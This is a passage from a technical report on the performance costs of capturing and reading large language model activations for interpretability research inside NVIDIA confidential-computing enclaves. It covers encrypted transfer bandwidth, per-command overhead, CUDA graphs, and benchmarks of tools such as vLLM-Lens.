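Encrypting the links between GPUs slows communication. On four B200s, the benchmark measured 10% to 18% less bandwidth, depending on the type of transfer, and about four times the delay for small writes. The effect on a whole job depends on how much data its GPUs exchange. With 1,024-token prompts on eight GPUs, confidential mode reduced throughput by 14.4% when the model generated 256 tokens per answer, but by only 1.1% when it generated 2,048. Collecting activations from existing text is almost entirely prefill, so the reduction is likely to be closer to 14.4%.

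The benchmark recommends that each GPU handle attention for different prompts, so that the GPUs do not have to merge attention results. With 32,000-token inputs, a 397-billion-parameter model set up this way lost 1.9%, while a 229-billion-parameter model that split attention between pairs of GPUs lost 14.5%. Other differences between the models may account for some of the gap. The recommended arrangement leaves less memory for research, because every GPU needs a full copy of the attention weights.

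A shared Blackwell server also has a security gap. Host software called Fabric Manager decides which GPUs form a group and programs the switches between them. The user can check the VM and the GPUs through attestation, but Yin and Wang found no way to verify Fabric Manager or the routing it programs. A developer who puts secret weights on such a server therefore has to trust its operator on that point.

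### Rack-scale systems

NVIDIA's next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, is meant to extend confidential computing from one server to a whole rack. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. VentureBeat reported that the system encrypts every connection between CPUs and GPUs and among the GPUs. In January 2026, NVIDIA planned for partners to offer the system from the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). NVIDIA's product page has since described the platform's chips as in full production.

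The rack has 20.7 TB of GPU memory, or 288 GB per GPU, according to the cloud company Spheron, which cites NVIDIA's specifications as of August 2026. The 744-billion-parameter model would take up only 1.5 TB at 16 bits. The remaining 19.2 TB could hold all 61 layers of the residual stream for about 22 million tokens, compared with 276,000 in the H200 example. This estimate ignores the memory needed for the KV cache and working space, and it assumes that NVIDIA's claim of rack-wide protection is correct. As of December 2026, rack-wide enclaves are on offer, but the largest group of GPUs with published confidential-computing benchmarks cited here is eight Blackwell GPUs in one server. An evaluator should therefore run a trial on a rack-wide enclave before designing a study around it.

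### Models that need more than one machine

Without a protected rack, a model too large for one server has to span several enclaves. Ordinary clusters connect GPUs in different machines with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly, bypassing the CPU. NVIDIA's release notes list it as incompatible with confidential mode, so data has to go from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to the second CPU, and then to the second GPU. Each transfer between a GPU and its CPU passes through the encrypted bounce buffer, at roughly 10 GB/s in the B200 benchmark.

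A standard called TDISP could eventually remove this detour. It lets a confidential VM verify a device and then give it direct access to protected memory over an encrypted connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it as an option for Blackwell with compatible CPUs and software, but according to the 2026 benchmark, the necessary support was not yet shipping for its test system. Direct transfers between machines would need TDISP on the network card as well as the GPU.

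Until then, the best approach is to send as little as possible between machines. Pipeline parallelism does this by putting the early layers on the first machine and the rest on the second, so only the residual stream crosses between them. At Kimi K2's width and 14,000 tokens per second, that is about 200 MB per second, the same rate as capturing one layer. This uses about 2% of the encrypted path's capacity. An 8,192-token prompt needs 117 MB, which takes about 12 milliseconds at 10 GB/s, plus network time.

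Tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across both machines, would need far more bandwidth than the pipeline. The machines typically combine their results twice per layer, so a 61-layer model needs 122 exchanges instead of one. Even if each machine sends only one vector per exchange, the traffic reaches about 24 GB/s, more than twice the capacity of a single encrypted path. Each exchange also delays the next computation, which cannot start until the exchange finishes.

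Pipeline parallelism leaves each machine idle while the other works unless the software keeps several batches in progress at once. A model like Kimi K3 may also have to send several vectors per token between machines, because its layers link back to earlier ones. The B200 benchmark describes pipeline parallelism as having almost no overhead in confidential mode, but it lists no pipeline run among its tests and did not measure traffic between machines. A small slowdown is plausible because the data volume is low, but only a trial would confirm it.

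Captured activations from the early layers also end up on one machine and those from the late layers on the other. This does not matter for a probe or an ordinary SAE, which needs only one layer. For a cross-layer transcoder, the researcher would have to send half of the captured data between the enclaves.

Two eight-GPU H200 servers can hold the 744-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Each GPU holds 93 GB of weights and has 48 GB left, the same as with 8-bit weights on one server. The second server therefore allows higher precision and adds 384 GB of memory left for research.

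### Studying an 8-bit version of the model

Quantising the weights, which means storing them at lower precision, is the cheaper way to make a model fit, but it also changes the activations. If quantisation replaces a weight matrix W with W + E, where E is the rounding error, a linear step produces Wx + Ex instead of Wx. Later layers receive this altered vector and add errors of their own.

Rounding error grows quickly as the number of bits falls. In a simple 8-bit format with 127 positive steps, rounding changes a weight by at most 0.4% of the largest weight in its block. In a 4-bit format with seven positive steps, the change can be up to 7%. These limits apply to single weights and do not measure how much a probe's accuracy or an SAE's features will shift.

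If quantisation changes an activation from x to x + δ, the score of a linear probe with weights w changes by w·δ. The probe's answer changes only if this shift moves the score across the threshold, so the cases closest to the threshold are most at risk. Training a new probe on the quantised model may restore accuracy, but the results then describe the quantised model rather than the original.

Whether an 8-bit copy is adequate depends on which version the company deploys. If customers use an 8-bit model, an evaluator should study that version, because a 16-bit copy would be less faithful to it. If the company serves the model at 16 bits, the evaluator should ask for a short run at that precision on two servers or on B300s. Running the same few hundred prompts through both versions would show how often the probe's output changes and whether the same SAE features become active. The evaluator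 can then decide whether the 8-bit copy is good enough for a longer study.

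## Moving activations between GPU and host through encrypted buffers

On eight H200s, the GPU memory left for research fills up after about 20 seconds if the software saves the residual stream at all 61 layers. To keep capturing, the software then has to move the activations to the confidential VM's memory. Without confidential mode, a GPU writes directly to host memory at about 55 GB/s. In confidential mode, the data passes through encrypted buffers, and a single program typically gets 10 to 12 GB/s.

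Activations must pass through encrypted buffers because the GPU cannot access the confidential VM's private memory. On AMD processors, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a hardware unit called the IOMMU lets devices access only the VM pages that the VM has marked as shared. This stops the host from using a device to spy on the VM, but it also blocks the GPU, even after the VM has attested it.

### One copy from GPU to host

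Suppose a researcher wants to copy one layer's activations for an 8,192-token prompt, which come to 117 MB. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the route on an H100. NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, which programs use to control the GPU, are partly closed-source, so the account of ordinary program data rests partly on inference from the encryption calls that the team intercepted. The copy works as follows:

1. When the enclave starts, the driver in the VM and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive session keys from it. Data going to the GPU and data coming back use different keys.
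2. A copy engine, a part of the GPU that only moves data, reads the activations from protected GPU memory. It encrypts them with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also produces a tag for detecting changes.
3. The copy engine writes the encrypted data to the bounce buffer in shared host memory.
4. Software on the CPU reads the buffer, checks the tag and decrypts the data into the VM's private memory.

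If the host changes the data in the buffer, the authentication tag no longer matches. The CPU and GPU also count their messages and feed the count into the cipher, so the host cannot replay an old message. When data moves from the CPU to the GPU, the CPU encrypts it and the GPU decrypts it.

The driver splits large copies into pieces. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid counted 17,505 decryption calls while a B200 sent about 8.4 GiB to the host, or about 517 KB per call, which matches the size of the bounce buffer. The 117 MB in the example would therefore take about 227 calls.

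The GPU's copy engines have their own AES hardware, but on the host an ordinary CPU core runs the cipher. Asad and Grunseid found that this kept one core about 77% busy during large copies. They put the encryption limit of one core at 13.9 GB/s, so a 10 GB/s path reaches 72% of that limit.

The host's operator can read the bounce buffer but sees only encrypted data, though AES-GCM does not hide a message's length. If a program copies each prompt's activations separately, an operator who can measure the size of a copy and knows the prompt's token count could calculate the bytes per token. For Kimi K2, this would be 14,336, which would reveal the model's width. Gu and colleagues found that the timing of the driver's own transfers could reveal differences in size, but they did not test activation transfers. Copying fixed-size batches that mix several prompts would make estimating the bytes per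 token much harder.

### Measured speeds

When NVIDIA released confidential mode for the H100 in early access, it measured transfers between CPU and GPU at roughly 4 GB/s and said CPU encryption was the limit. Yin and Wang later measured about 10 GB/s on an H200, a GPU of the same generation. This suggests that most of the improvement came from faster CPUs or better software, although nobody has compared the two set-ups directly.

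| Set-up | To the GPU | To the host | Without protection (to GPU / to host) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, early access (NVIDIA) | About 4 GB/s | About 4 GB/s | Not given |
| One H200 (Yin and Wang) | 10.0 GB/s | 10.4 GB/s | 55.3 / 55.1 GB/s |
| One B200, one thread (Asad and Grunseid) | 10.2 GB/s | 10.7 GB/s | Not given for this test |
| One B300, one context (Yin and Wang) | 11.3 GB/s | 12.1 GB/s | 55.5 / 57.4 GB/s |
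| One B300, many processes (Yin and Wang) | 34.2 GB/s | 40.0 GB/s | 55.6 / 57.4 GB/s |

Asad and Grunseid also give a much lower figure in a passage on links between GPUs, where they put transfers to the GPU at 3.5 GB/s in confidential mode and 51.6 GB/s outside it. They do not explain why the 3.5 GB/s figure differs from their 10 GB/s. Smaller copies could explain the gap, since their own test of copy sizes measured 1.86 GB/s at 64 KB and 4.93 GB/s at 256 KB. Too many threads could also explain it, since sixteen threads cut the speed to 5.4 GB/s. The 10 GB/s figure is better for planning because it comes from tests that the paper describes and agrees with the measurements by Yin and Wang.

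Yin and Wang work for Phala, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. Both companies sell confidential computing, so both teams have a commercial interest in showing that its overhead is small or easy to fix. This is a reason for caution about the gains they report from their own patches. It is less of a concern for the raw transfer speeds, because both teams measured 10 to 12 GB/s for large copies through a single context. An academic study, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), also identifies these encrypted transfers, along with a delay whenever the CPU starts work on the GPU, as the main sources of overhead in confidential GPUs.

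### Why extra threads and streams do not help

Programs normally speed up transfers by running several at once. Most programs have one CUDA context, which is their working environment on a GPU. Within it, a program can open several streams, which are separate queues of work. On an ordinary GPU, copies in different streams can overlap.

In confidential mode, copies from the GPU to the host run one after another, even when they are issued on separate streams. Yin and Wang timed 32-byte copies from a B300 to the host, and each took 40 microseconds with one stream and 39 with sixteen. Outside confidential mode, sixteen streams cut the time per copy from 17 to 13 microseconds. An H200 showed the same pattern.

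Opening more contexts increases the total speed. On an RTX PRO 6000, it rose from about 5 GB/s with one context to about 35 GB/s with 24. Another test on the same card started from about 11.5 GB/s, and the paper does not explain the gap. Asad and Grunseid concluded instead, from the B200, that encryption can only scale across GPUs, but they added threads within a single context, which explains the disagreement. Yin and Wang reached 40 GB/s with many processes. That is almost three times what one core can encrypt by Asad and Grunseid's estimate, so several cores must have shared the work.

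The two teams also disagree somewhat about what limits speed within one context. Asad and Grunseid point to the single core, while Yin and Wang point to the small number of secure channels a context can use. When Yin and Wang switched off the CPU's basic AES instructions, combined traffic in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s, so the CPU's encryption does matter. Switching off only the newest and widest versions of those instructions reduced traffic by only 3.4%, which suggests that a faster cipher would add little. Whichever explanation is right, a researcher who needs more speed has to use more contexts or more GPUs.

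Extra contexts are slow to set up. Yin and Wang needed 5.2 seconds to create eight of them and 3.9 seconds to close them, so a capture program should open them once and keep them open. NVIDIA (2024) also capped the total at 18 in its H100 release notes, because the GPU has a limited number of secure copy channels.

### Copies that make the program wait

An asynchronous copy lets a program keep running while the data moves. PyTorch, which most researchers use, offers this through its non_blocking option. Yin and Wang found that a program in confidential mode can still set this option, but it waits for the whole copy to finish. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* confirms that confidential mode can make many asynchronous copies effectively synchronous.

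Even tiny copies can slow a model down in confidential mode. After each step, serving software copies the newly chosen tokens to the host, normally while the GPU computes the next step. Asad and Grunseid ran the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on a B200 with 64 requests at a time. In confidential mode, throughput fell 39%, from 11,137 tokens per second to 6,805, and GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%, because the GPU kept waiting for the copy.

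The remedy is to give the copy to a separate thread. That thread still has to wait, but the main program can send the GPU its next step in the meantime. This change cut Asad and Grunseid's time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection. Yin and Wang reported smaller gains from a similar patch: about 10% on a B300 with 512 requests at a time, in a test they did not get to rerun, and 6% to 7% on an H200.

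### The fixed cost of each copy

Every copy also adds a delay that does not depend on its size. Published values for this delay range from 3 to 330 microseconds, mainly because they come from measurements of different things.

The lowest value, 3 to 6 microseconds, is Asad and Grunseid's figure for setting up the cipher on the CPU, which is only part of a copy. In their test of copy sizes, 4 KB moved at 0.13 GB/s, or about 32 microseconds per copy, and 64 KB took only slightly longer. Yin and Wang measured a similar 35 to 40 microseconds for whole 32-byte copies on the H200 and B300. Both teams therefore found that a small copy takes 30 to 40 microseconds, about a tenth of which is cipher setup.

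Yin and Wang's figure of 330 microseconds is harder to explain, because they describe it as a delay on every crossing, yet their own 32-byte copies took only 40 microseconds. They inferred the 330-microsecond figure from the timing of a running model rather than by tracing the driver. In that model, calls that allocate new memory and then copy data to the GPU took 1,389 microseconds on average in confidential mode, compared with 32 outside it. Copies into existing memory took 31 microseconds, compared with 25.

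The slowdown almost disappeared when Yin and Wang made the software finish each copy before starting the next, so the slow calls may have spent much of their time waiting behind other copies. Although newly allocated memory looks like the cause, a patch that reused the same memory brought no improvement. For planning, 40 microseconds is a fair estimate for a copy into existing memory when nothing else is using the path, and 330 microseconds is a cautious allowance when the path is busy.

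The fixed cost makes it important to copy activations in large batches. If c is the fixed cost, s the size of the copy and B the top speed, then

time = c + s/B.

With c at 40 microseconds and B at 10 GB/s, the formula gives about 7.2 GB/s for a 1 MB copy, and Asad and Grunseid measured 7.21. A single 14,336-byte vector from Kimi K2 would move at only 0.35 GB/s, but a batch of about 250 vectors (3.6 MB) reaches 90% of the top speed. If c were 330 microseconds, reaching 90% would take about 2,070 vectors, or 30 MB, which is still only about 0.1% of the 30 GB left on each H200 in the earlier budget.

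Copying vectors one by one could stop a capture job. At 14,000 tokens per second and 61 layers, the software would need to make 854,000 copies per second. Even at 40 microseconds per copy, moving one second's worth of activations would take about 34 seconds.

### Conflicting statements about pinned memory

Programs that move a lot of data usually allocate pinned memory, which is host memory that the operating system will not move, so a GPU can read and write it directly. Published reports appear to conflict on whether this works in confidential mode. NVIDIA's 2024 release notes list functions that use pinned memory as unsupported on the H100 and name sample programs that fail for this reason. Asad and Grunseid say pinned buffers are also unavailable on their B200 system. But Yin and Wang allocated pinned memory and copied data into it on Blackwell GPUs.

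Newer software most likely accepts requests for pinned memory without providing the benefit. Yin and Wang's copies into pinned memory still went through the bounce buffer and made the program wait. Asad and Grunseid write that requesting pinned memory has no advantage, and their patched software skips the request. A researcher can therefore expect code that uses pinned memory to run on a recent system, but not to run faster because of it. On an older H100 system, the same code may not run at all.

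### Goodfire's capture pipeline in confidential mode

Goodfire built its capture software for Kimi K2 on ordinary GPUs, aiming never to make the model wait for the host. The software is a useful test case because it relies on several features that confidential mode restricts.

When the model finishes a layer whose activations the researcher wants, the software copies them into a staging buffer elsewhere in GPU memory. Goodfire reserves this memory in advance so that allocation does not delay the model. This copying happens entirely within the GPU, so confidential mode should barely affect it.

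The software then adds a short record to a ring buffer, a fixed-size queue in host memory. The record holds a reference to the activations, details of the text they came from, and a CUDA event, which signals when the copy into the staging buffer has finished. The ring buffer can sit in the VM's private memory and needs no change. The signal from the GPU must now cross the encrypted path, but this adds little delay. Asad and Grunseid measured 1.67 microseconds for waiting on the GPU in confidential mode and 1.62 outside it. They warn that programs can't rely on CUDA events to measure time in this mode, but Goodfire uses them only as signals.

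A separate "sidecar" thread waits for the signal and copies the activations from the staging buffer to pinned host memory. This step changes the most inside the enclave, because the GPU can no longer access pinned memory directly, the data goes through the bounce buffer, and the thread has to wait for each copy. The basic design should still work because Goodfire had already moved this work off the main thread, which is the same remedy that Asad and Grunseid, and Yin and Wang, apply to serving software.

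If the sidecar thread shares a context with the model, a small copy that the model needs for its next step may still have to wait behind a 117 MB transfer, which takes about 11 milliseconds. Yin and Wang saw a similar delay when the serving software on a B300 repeatedly loaded 1.1 GiB of cached attention data from the host. Confidential mode raised the time to the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. At the measured speeds, the slower transfer explains only about 85 milliseconds of that increase per load. Most of the rest disappeared when the software stopped overlapping its steps, which brought the time down to 413 milliseconds.

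Researchers can reduce this risk by splitting each transfer into pieces of about 4 MB, which take less than half a millisecond each and still run at about 90% of full speed. They should also stop the serving software from moving its key-value cache to host memory, because that traffic would compete with the capture. Running the capture in its own process with its own context would be a more thorough solution, but the two processes would have to share GPU memory, and a sample program that does this was among those that failed on the H100 in 2024. Asad and Grunseid report that sharing between processes works on their B200 system, but neither team tried it for capturing activations.

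In Goodfire's design, a final thread sorts the activations, compresses them and writes them to disk. Sorting is necessary because the serving software packs tokens from several texts into one batch and splits long texts into chunks. The thread uses the records from the ring buffer to match each vector to its token. Inside an enclave, the thread works on decrypted data in the VM's private memory, so the sorting and compression need no change. It must then encrypt the data a second time for storage, at speeds that depend on the disks.

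Goodfire captured activations only while the model processed existing text, and did not use CUDA graphs, which replay many GPU commands at once. That was reasonable on ordinary GPUs, but each separate command takes longer in confidential mode, so the model itself may process fewer than 14,000 tokens per second.

### How much the path can carry

At 14,000 tokens per second, Kimi K2's residual stream comes to about 0.2 GB/s for one layer and 12.2 GB/s for all 61, as calculated earlier. The next table compares the data rates of several kinds of capture with a path of 10 GB/s per GPU. The last column assumes each of eight GPUs copies a different eighth of the data.

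| Data captured at 14,000 tokens per second | Total | Share of one GPU's path | Share of each path with eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 SAE features per token, 1 layer | 0.005 GB/s | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Residual stream, 1 layer | 0.2 GB/s | 2% | 0.3% |
| Residual stream, 4 layers | 0.8 GB/s | 8% | 1% |
| Residual stream, 61 layers | 12.2 GB/s | 122% | 15% |
| Values inside the experts, 60 layers | 31 GB/s | 310% | 39% |
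| Residual stream, attention and feed-forward outputs, 61 layers | 37 GB/s | 367% | 46% |
| Attention patterns for 8,192-token prompts, 61 layers | 896 GB/s | 8,960% | 1,120% |

Copying activations from a single layer would slow the model by only about 2%, even if the model stopped during every copy, provided the software copied in large batches. Most probes, and any SAE trained on one layer, need only this much copying.

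Capturing all 61 layers through one GPU would produce data slightly faster than the encrypted path to the host could carry it. On an H200, the excess would build up in GPU memory at about 2 GB/s and fill the remaining 30 GB in roughly 15 seconds. The model would then have to slow down to about 11,400 tokens per second, or about 6,300 if it also had to stop during each copy. Without encryption, the same data would use 22% of one GPU's bandwidth to the host.

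Spreading the copies over eight GPUs solves the problem. Every GPU holds the same complete vectors, so each one can save about eight of the 61 layers. Each GPU's path to the host then carries about 1.5 GB/s. Even if the model stopped during every copy, it would still process about 12,100 tokens per second. At 10 GB/s per GPU, the eight paths could keep up with a model processing about 91,000 tokens per second.

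The calculation assumes that eight GPUs can copy at full speed at once. Asad and Grunseid recommend spreading the work across GPUs, but neither they nor Yin and Wang report a test with all eight copying simultaneously. Each GPU would need its own CPU core for decryption, and the same CPUs also have to compress the data and encrypt it for storage. A short trial would show whether all eight GPUs can copy at full speed under that load.

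Complete attention patterns are still too large to copy without slowing the model. The patterns for one 8,192-token prompt take up 524 GB and would take 6.6 seconds to copy over eight paths, while the model processes the prompt in about 0.6 seconds. Even without the half that causal masking sets to zero, copying would slow the model to about a fifth of its normal speed. Researchers who keep only the largest attention weights should therefore select them on the GPU before copying.

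Host memory can hold the output of a full capture only for a short time. Yin and Wang's B300 server had 3,072 GB of host memory. A full capture at 12.2 GB/s would fill it in about four minutes, even if nothing else used it, while capturing one layer would take more than four hours to fill it.

Very long jobs may also run into limits of the encryption. According to NVIDIA, each channel in the H100's 2024 software numbers its messages with a 96-bit value. Once the numbers run out, transfers fail and the user has to restart the VM. At 517 KB per message, the 43 TB from one layer would take about 83 million messages, and the 2.6 PB from all layers about 5 billion. A full 96-bit counter would not run out at these volumes, but NVIDIA does not say how many of the bits it uses for counting. Saving progress often would limit the work lost to a restart.

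### Loading weights, SAEs and saved data

The same limits apply to data going to the GPU. The 7.5 GB SAE from the earlier budget would take less than a second to load at 10 GB/s. The 61 SAEs do not fit in memory together, and loading them one after another would take about 46 seconds through one GPU or 6 seconds through eight. A single pass through 43 TB of saved activations would take about 72 minutes through one GPU, if the disks could read that fast.

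Badly suited software can transfer data far more slowly than the path allows. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model onto a B300 with the standard method, or about 0.2 GB/s. When they spread the work over eight contexts opened in advance, the same model loaded in 8.4 seconds. At these speeds, a 744 GB model would take almost an hour to load with the standard method and about 100 seconds with the eight contexts.

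Frequent switching between models greatly increases this overhead. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) alternated between three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on one H100. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection, and they attribute the difference mainly to the extra encryption when loading models. An evaluator comparing two models, or two versions of one model, should therefore run all the prompts through the first before loading the second.

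### Giving the GPU direct access

TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), mentioned earlier for transfers between machines, could also remove the need for a bounce buffer between GPU and host. AMD's version is called SEV-TIO and Intel's is TDX Connect.

*AMD SEV-SNP* describes how a device gains direct access to a VM's private memory on AMD hardware. The device first proves its identity to the VM, which also checks the device's firmware. Hardware at both ends encrypts the PCIe link. Once the VM has accepted the device, the IOMMU lets the device read and write the VM's private memory directly. The data no longer passes through shared memory, and no CPU core has to encrypt or decrypt it.

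For activation capture, TDISP would remove the extra copy and the CPU bottleneck. Pinned memory could work as intended again, and Goodfire's pipeline might run with little or no change. If transfers returned to about 55 GB/s, one GPU could transfer activations from all 61 layers with plenty of bandwidth to spare. These are expectations, because none of the benchmarks cited here tested a GPU with TDISP switched on.

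The CPU, the GPU and the software in the VM must all support the standard. *AMD SEV-SNP* reports that by August 2026, current AMD processors could use it with suitable devices. GPUs appear to be further behind. Gu and colleagues could not use the standard on their H100 system. In May 2026, Yin and Wang described it as future work for Blackwell, and in June, Asad and Grunseid were still waiting for support on their B200 system.

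It is unclear from these reports whether any provider offers direct access for GPUs in December 2026. Researchers should plan for 10 GB/s per GPU unless their provider can show that direct access is active. On AMD systems, they can check this themselves in the attestation report, which shows whether SEV-TIO is present.

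## Probes, steering and other ways to read activations while the model runs

Copying one layer of Kimi K2's activations to the host uses only about 2% of the capacity of a single GPU's encrypted path, so probes and steering rarely move enough data to slow a model down. They lose time because the usual tools for reading activations make the CPU send commands to the GPU one by one, and each command takes longer in confidential mode.

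### How a hook reads or changes an activation

A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to one layer of a model. PyTorch calls it whenever the layer finishes and passes it the layer's output. The hook can copy that output or return a changed version, which the next layer receives. A script that runs one prompt at a time needs little more than hooks.

A serving engine batches many requests, so the hook must also match each vector to its request. In vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, the hook may receive 900 vectors from a new prompt alongside single vectors from answers already in progress.

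vLLM-Lens, an open-source plugin from the UK AI Security Institute, adds this bookkeeping to vLLM:

1. The researcher sends a request with an extra setting that asks for the residual stream or supplies a steering vector. The plugin attaches any missing hooks and sends the steering vector to vLLM's worker processes, usually one per GPU.
2. During each pass, the hook looks up where each request's tokens start in the batch. It copies or edits only the vectors of requests that asked for this, so one batch can mix steered, probed and ordinary requests.
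3. The worker moves the copied vectors to host memory, compresses them without loss and holds them until the request finishes.
4. The plugin collects the vectors and returns them with the answer. It first removes any that belong to surplus tokens, because the engine sometimes computes further ahead than it needs to.

The program that receives the answer must also run inside the enclave, or the plugin would send raw activations across the boundary. Activations waiting to be sent can also take up a lot of host memory. For 32 requests of 11,000 tokens each, the activations from all 61 layers of Kimi K2 together take up about 308 GB before compression.

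GPUs that share a layer all hold the same residual stream, so vLLM-Lens captures it on only one of them. It steers on every GPU to keep their copies identical. Capturing on one GPU saves work on an ordinary server, but in confidential mode it sends all the data through that GPU's encrypted path, which is too slow to carry all 61 layers at 14,000 tokens per second. To capture that much, a researcher would have to change the plugin so that each GPU saves some of the layers.

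### How fast vLLM-Lens runs on ordinary GPUs

vLLM-Lens's developers benchmarked the plugin by generating 1,000 completions with OPT-30B, an older open model from Meta, and capturing one layer's activations for every token. On a single GPU, vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than hooks in Hugging Face's Transformers library. It was 10.6 times faster than the interpretability tool nnsight (version 0.6.3) and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens, another such tool. The developers had tuned vLLM-Lens on the same cluster, which may have favoured it. In an early test, a newer version of nnsight matched vLLM-Lens's speed on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four.

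They also ran three lie-detection probes over 371 role-playing samples on much larger models:

| Model | Parameters | H100 GPUs | Time for the whole evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1 min 58 s |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1 min 56 s |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3 min 22 s |
| GLM-5, 8-bit | 745 billion | 20 | 5 min 43 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4 min 26 s |

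All these tests ran outside enclaves. The three largest models needed four or five machines each, so running them inside enclaves would require linking several enclaves. The developers used pipeline parallelism between machines, which also sends the least data over the slow encrypted connection.

The plugin covers only the residual stream, so a researcher who wants attention patterns or a record of which experts the router selected has to write additional hooks.

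### Why hooks switch off CUDA graphs

Generating one token takes hundreds of GPU operations or more. To avoid sending them individually, vLLM records the sequence once as a CUDA graph and replays it with far fewer commands. The replay contains only GPU operations, as McCann-Sayles and Verma explain, so a Python hook never runs. vLLM-Lens therefore switches vLLM to eager mode, in which the CPU sends every operation separately.

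Eager mode can be very slow even without protection. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid ran the model Qwen3.5-9B on one B200 with eight requests at a time. Its speed fell from 1,772 tokens per second with CUDA graphs to 246 in eager mode, a factor of 7.2.

The reported loss for vLLM-Lens was much smaller, about 20% compared with plain vLLM. The workload probably explains much of the difference. With a larger model and 1,000 completions to generate, each command gives the GPU more work, so it spends less time waiting for the next one. The published comparison also doesn't state whether plain vLLM was using CUDA graphs.

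### What each command costs in confidential mode

In confidential mode, commands reach the GPU through an encrypted channel to a small control processor on the chip. Asad and Grunseid found that this raised the time per command on one B200 from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a confidential VM with eight B200s, a command took about 31 microseconds.

Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured how much protection slowed commands. On a B300, a Blackwell GPU, the time rose 3.5-fold, from 7.4 to 26 microseconds. On Hopper GPUs, it only about doubled. Most of the delay came from preparing the encryption rather than from the encryption itself. Verma and Drean could not explain why Blackwell was worse, or why its overhead doubled when they went from one GPU to several.

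To show how these delays add up, Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitates one decode step of a 36-layer model, with about 181 commands. The table compares it with their test of Qwen3.5-9B.

| Test on one B200 | Without protection | Confidential mode | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic step, eager mode | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 2.41× |
| Synthetic step, one full CUDA graph | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 1.04× |
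| Qwen3.5-9B, eager mode | 246 tokens/s | 127 tokens/s | 1.94× |
| Qwen3.5-9B, vLLM's usual CUDA graphs | 1,772 tokens/s | 1,179 tokens/s | 1.50× |

At 12 microseconds each, 181 commands would add 2.2 milliseconds to the synthetic step. The measured increase in eager mode was 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds per command, so 12 microseconds is best treated as a minimum.

The real model slowed down even with CUDA graphs because vLLM splits the recording at every attention layer instead of capturing a whole step as one graph. This leaves about 185 commands per step. In eager mode, confidential mode added about 30 milliseconds to each step, which corresponds to 1,500 to 2,500 commands at 12 to 20 microseconds per command.

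Yin and Wang, by contrast, write that eager mode slowed their protected and unprotected runs equally, and they attribute the decoding slowdown mainly to small memory copies. However, they give no timings for the eager test, and two other teams measured slower commands directly, one on the same type of GPU. Both findings could be correct if Yin and Wang's test used long GPU operations, because the CPU can send further commands while the GPU is busy, and slower commands then cause no delay.

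### The test with GLM-5.1

Pour Demain ran vLLM-Lens with GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s in one of Tinfoil's enclaves. McCann-Sayles and Verma report an overhead of 33% to 38% compared with the same set-up without protection. They break it down as follows:

| Configuration | Without protection | Confidential mode | Overhead | Overhead given for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
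| vLLM with CUDA graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM in eager mode, no vLLM-Lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| vLLM-Lens, which requires eager mode | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

McCann-Sayles and Verma report separate percentages for GLM-5.1, so the times in seconds appear to come from another model. They do not name that model or say what they timed. The overhead for GLM-5.1 was therefore 33.4%, and the 38.3% most likely belongs to the other model.

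Most of the overhead came from eager mode. Without vLLM-Lens, eager mode alone produced 33.1%, so the hooks added at most about five percentage points. This comparison exists only for the unnamed model. The jump from 6.7% to 33.4% for GLM-5.1 fits the same explanation but doesn't show how much came from the hooks and how much from eager mode.

The percentages also leave out the largest slowdown, because they compare eager mode inside the enclave with eager mode outside it. Eager mode means giving up CUDA graphs, which made the unnamed model 3.6 times slower even outside the enclave. The model took 0.445 seconds with plain vLLM on an ordinary server and 2.168 seconds with vLLM-Lens in the enclave, 4.9 times as long.

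McCann-Sayles and Verma conclude that tools not designed for confidential mode work well enough. That is a reasonable judgement for an audit of a few thousand short prompts, but less so for long reasoning traces, because the model has to generate every token in the slow mode.

The overhead is likely to exceed 33% on Blackwell GPUs, because commands slow down more there than on the H200. Verma and Drean found that eager mode added 25 to 35 percentage points to vLLM's overhead during decoding. Even with CUDA graphs on, Kimi K2.6 took 49% longer per token on eight B300s with 32 concurrent requests, and 118% longer with one.

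### Keeping more of the model on CUDA graphs

Most studies need activations from only a few layers. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, vLLM could run just those layers in eager mode and keep the rest on CUDA graphs, but they leave this for future work.

Their timings allow a rough estimate of the benefit. Inside the enclave, the run took 0.494 seconds with graphs and 1.62 seconds longer in eager mode. If that extra time is spread evenly over 61 layers, each layer run in eager mode adds about 27 milliseconds. Hooking one layer would then raise the total to about 0.52 seconds, and hooking four would raise it to about 0.60. The true figures would be somewhat higher because each break in a graph adds its own commands.

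Another option is to record the capture as part of the graph. Copying a vector within GPU memory is a GPU operation, so vLLM could replay it along with the layer. Every copy would have to go to the same buffer, and the software would have to empty that buffer before the next step overwrote it. This would avoid eager mode, but it requires changing the engine rather than adding a few lines of Python.

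### Generating first and reading afterwards

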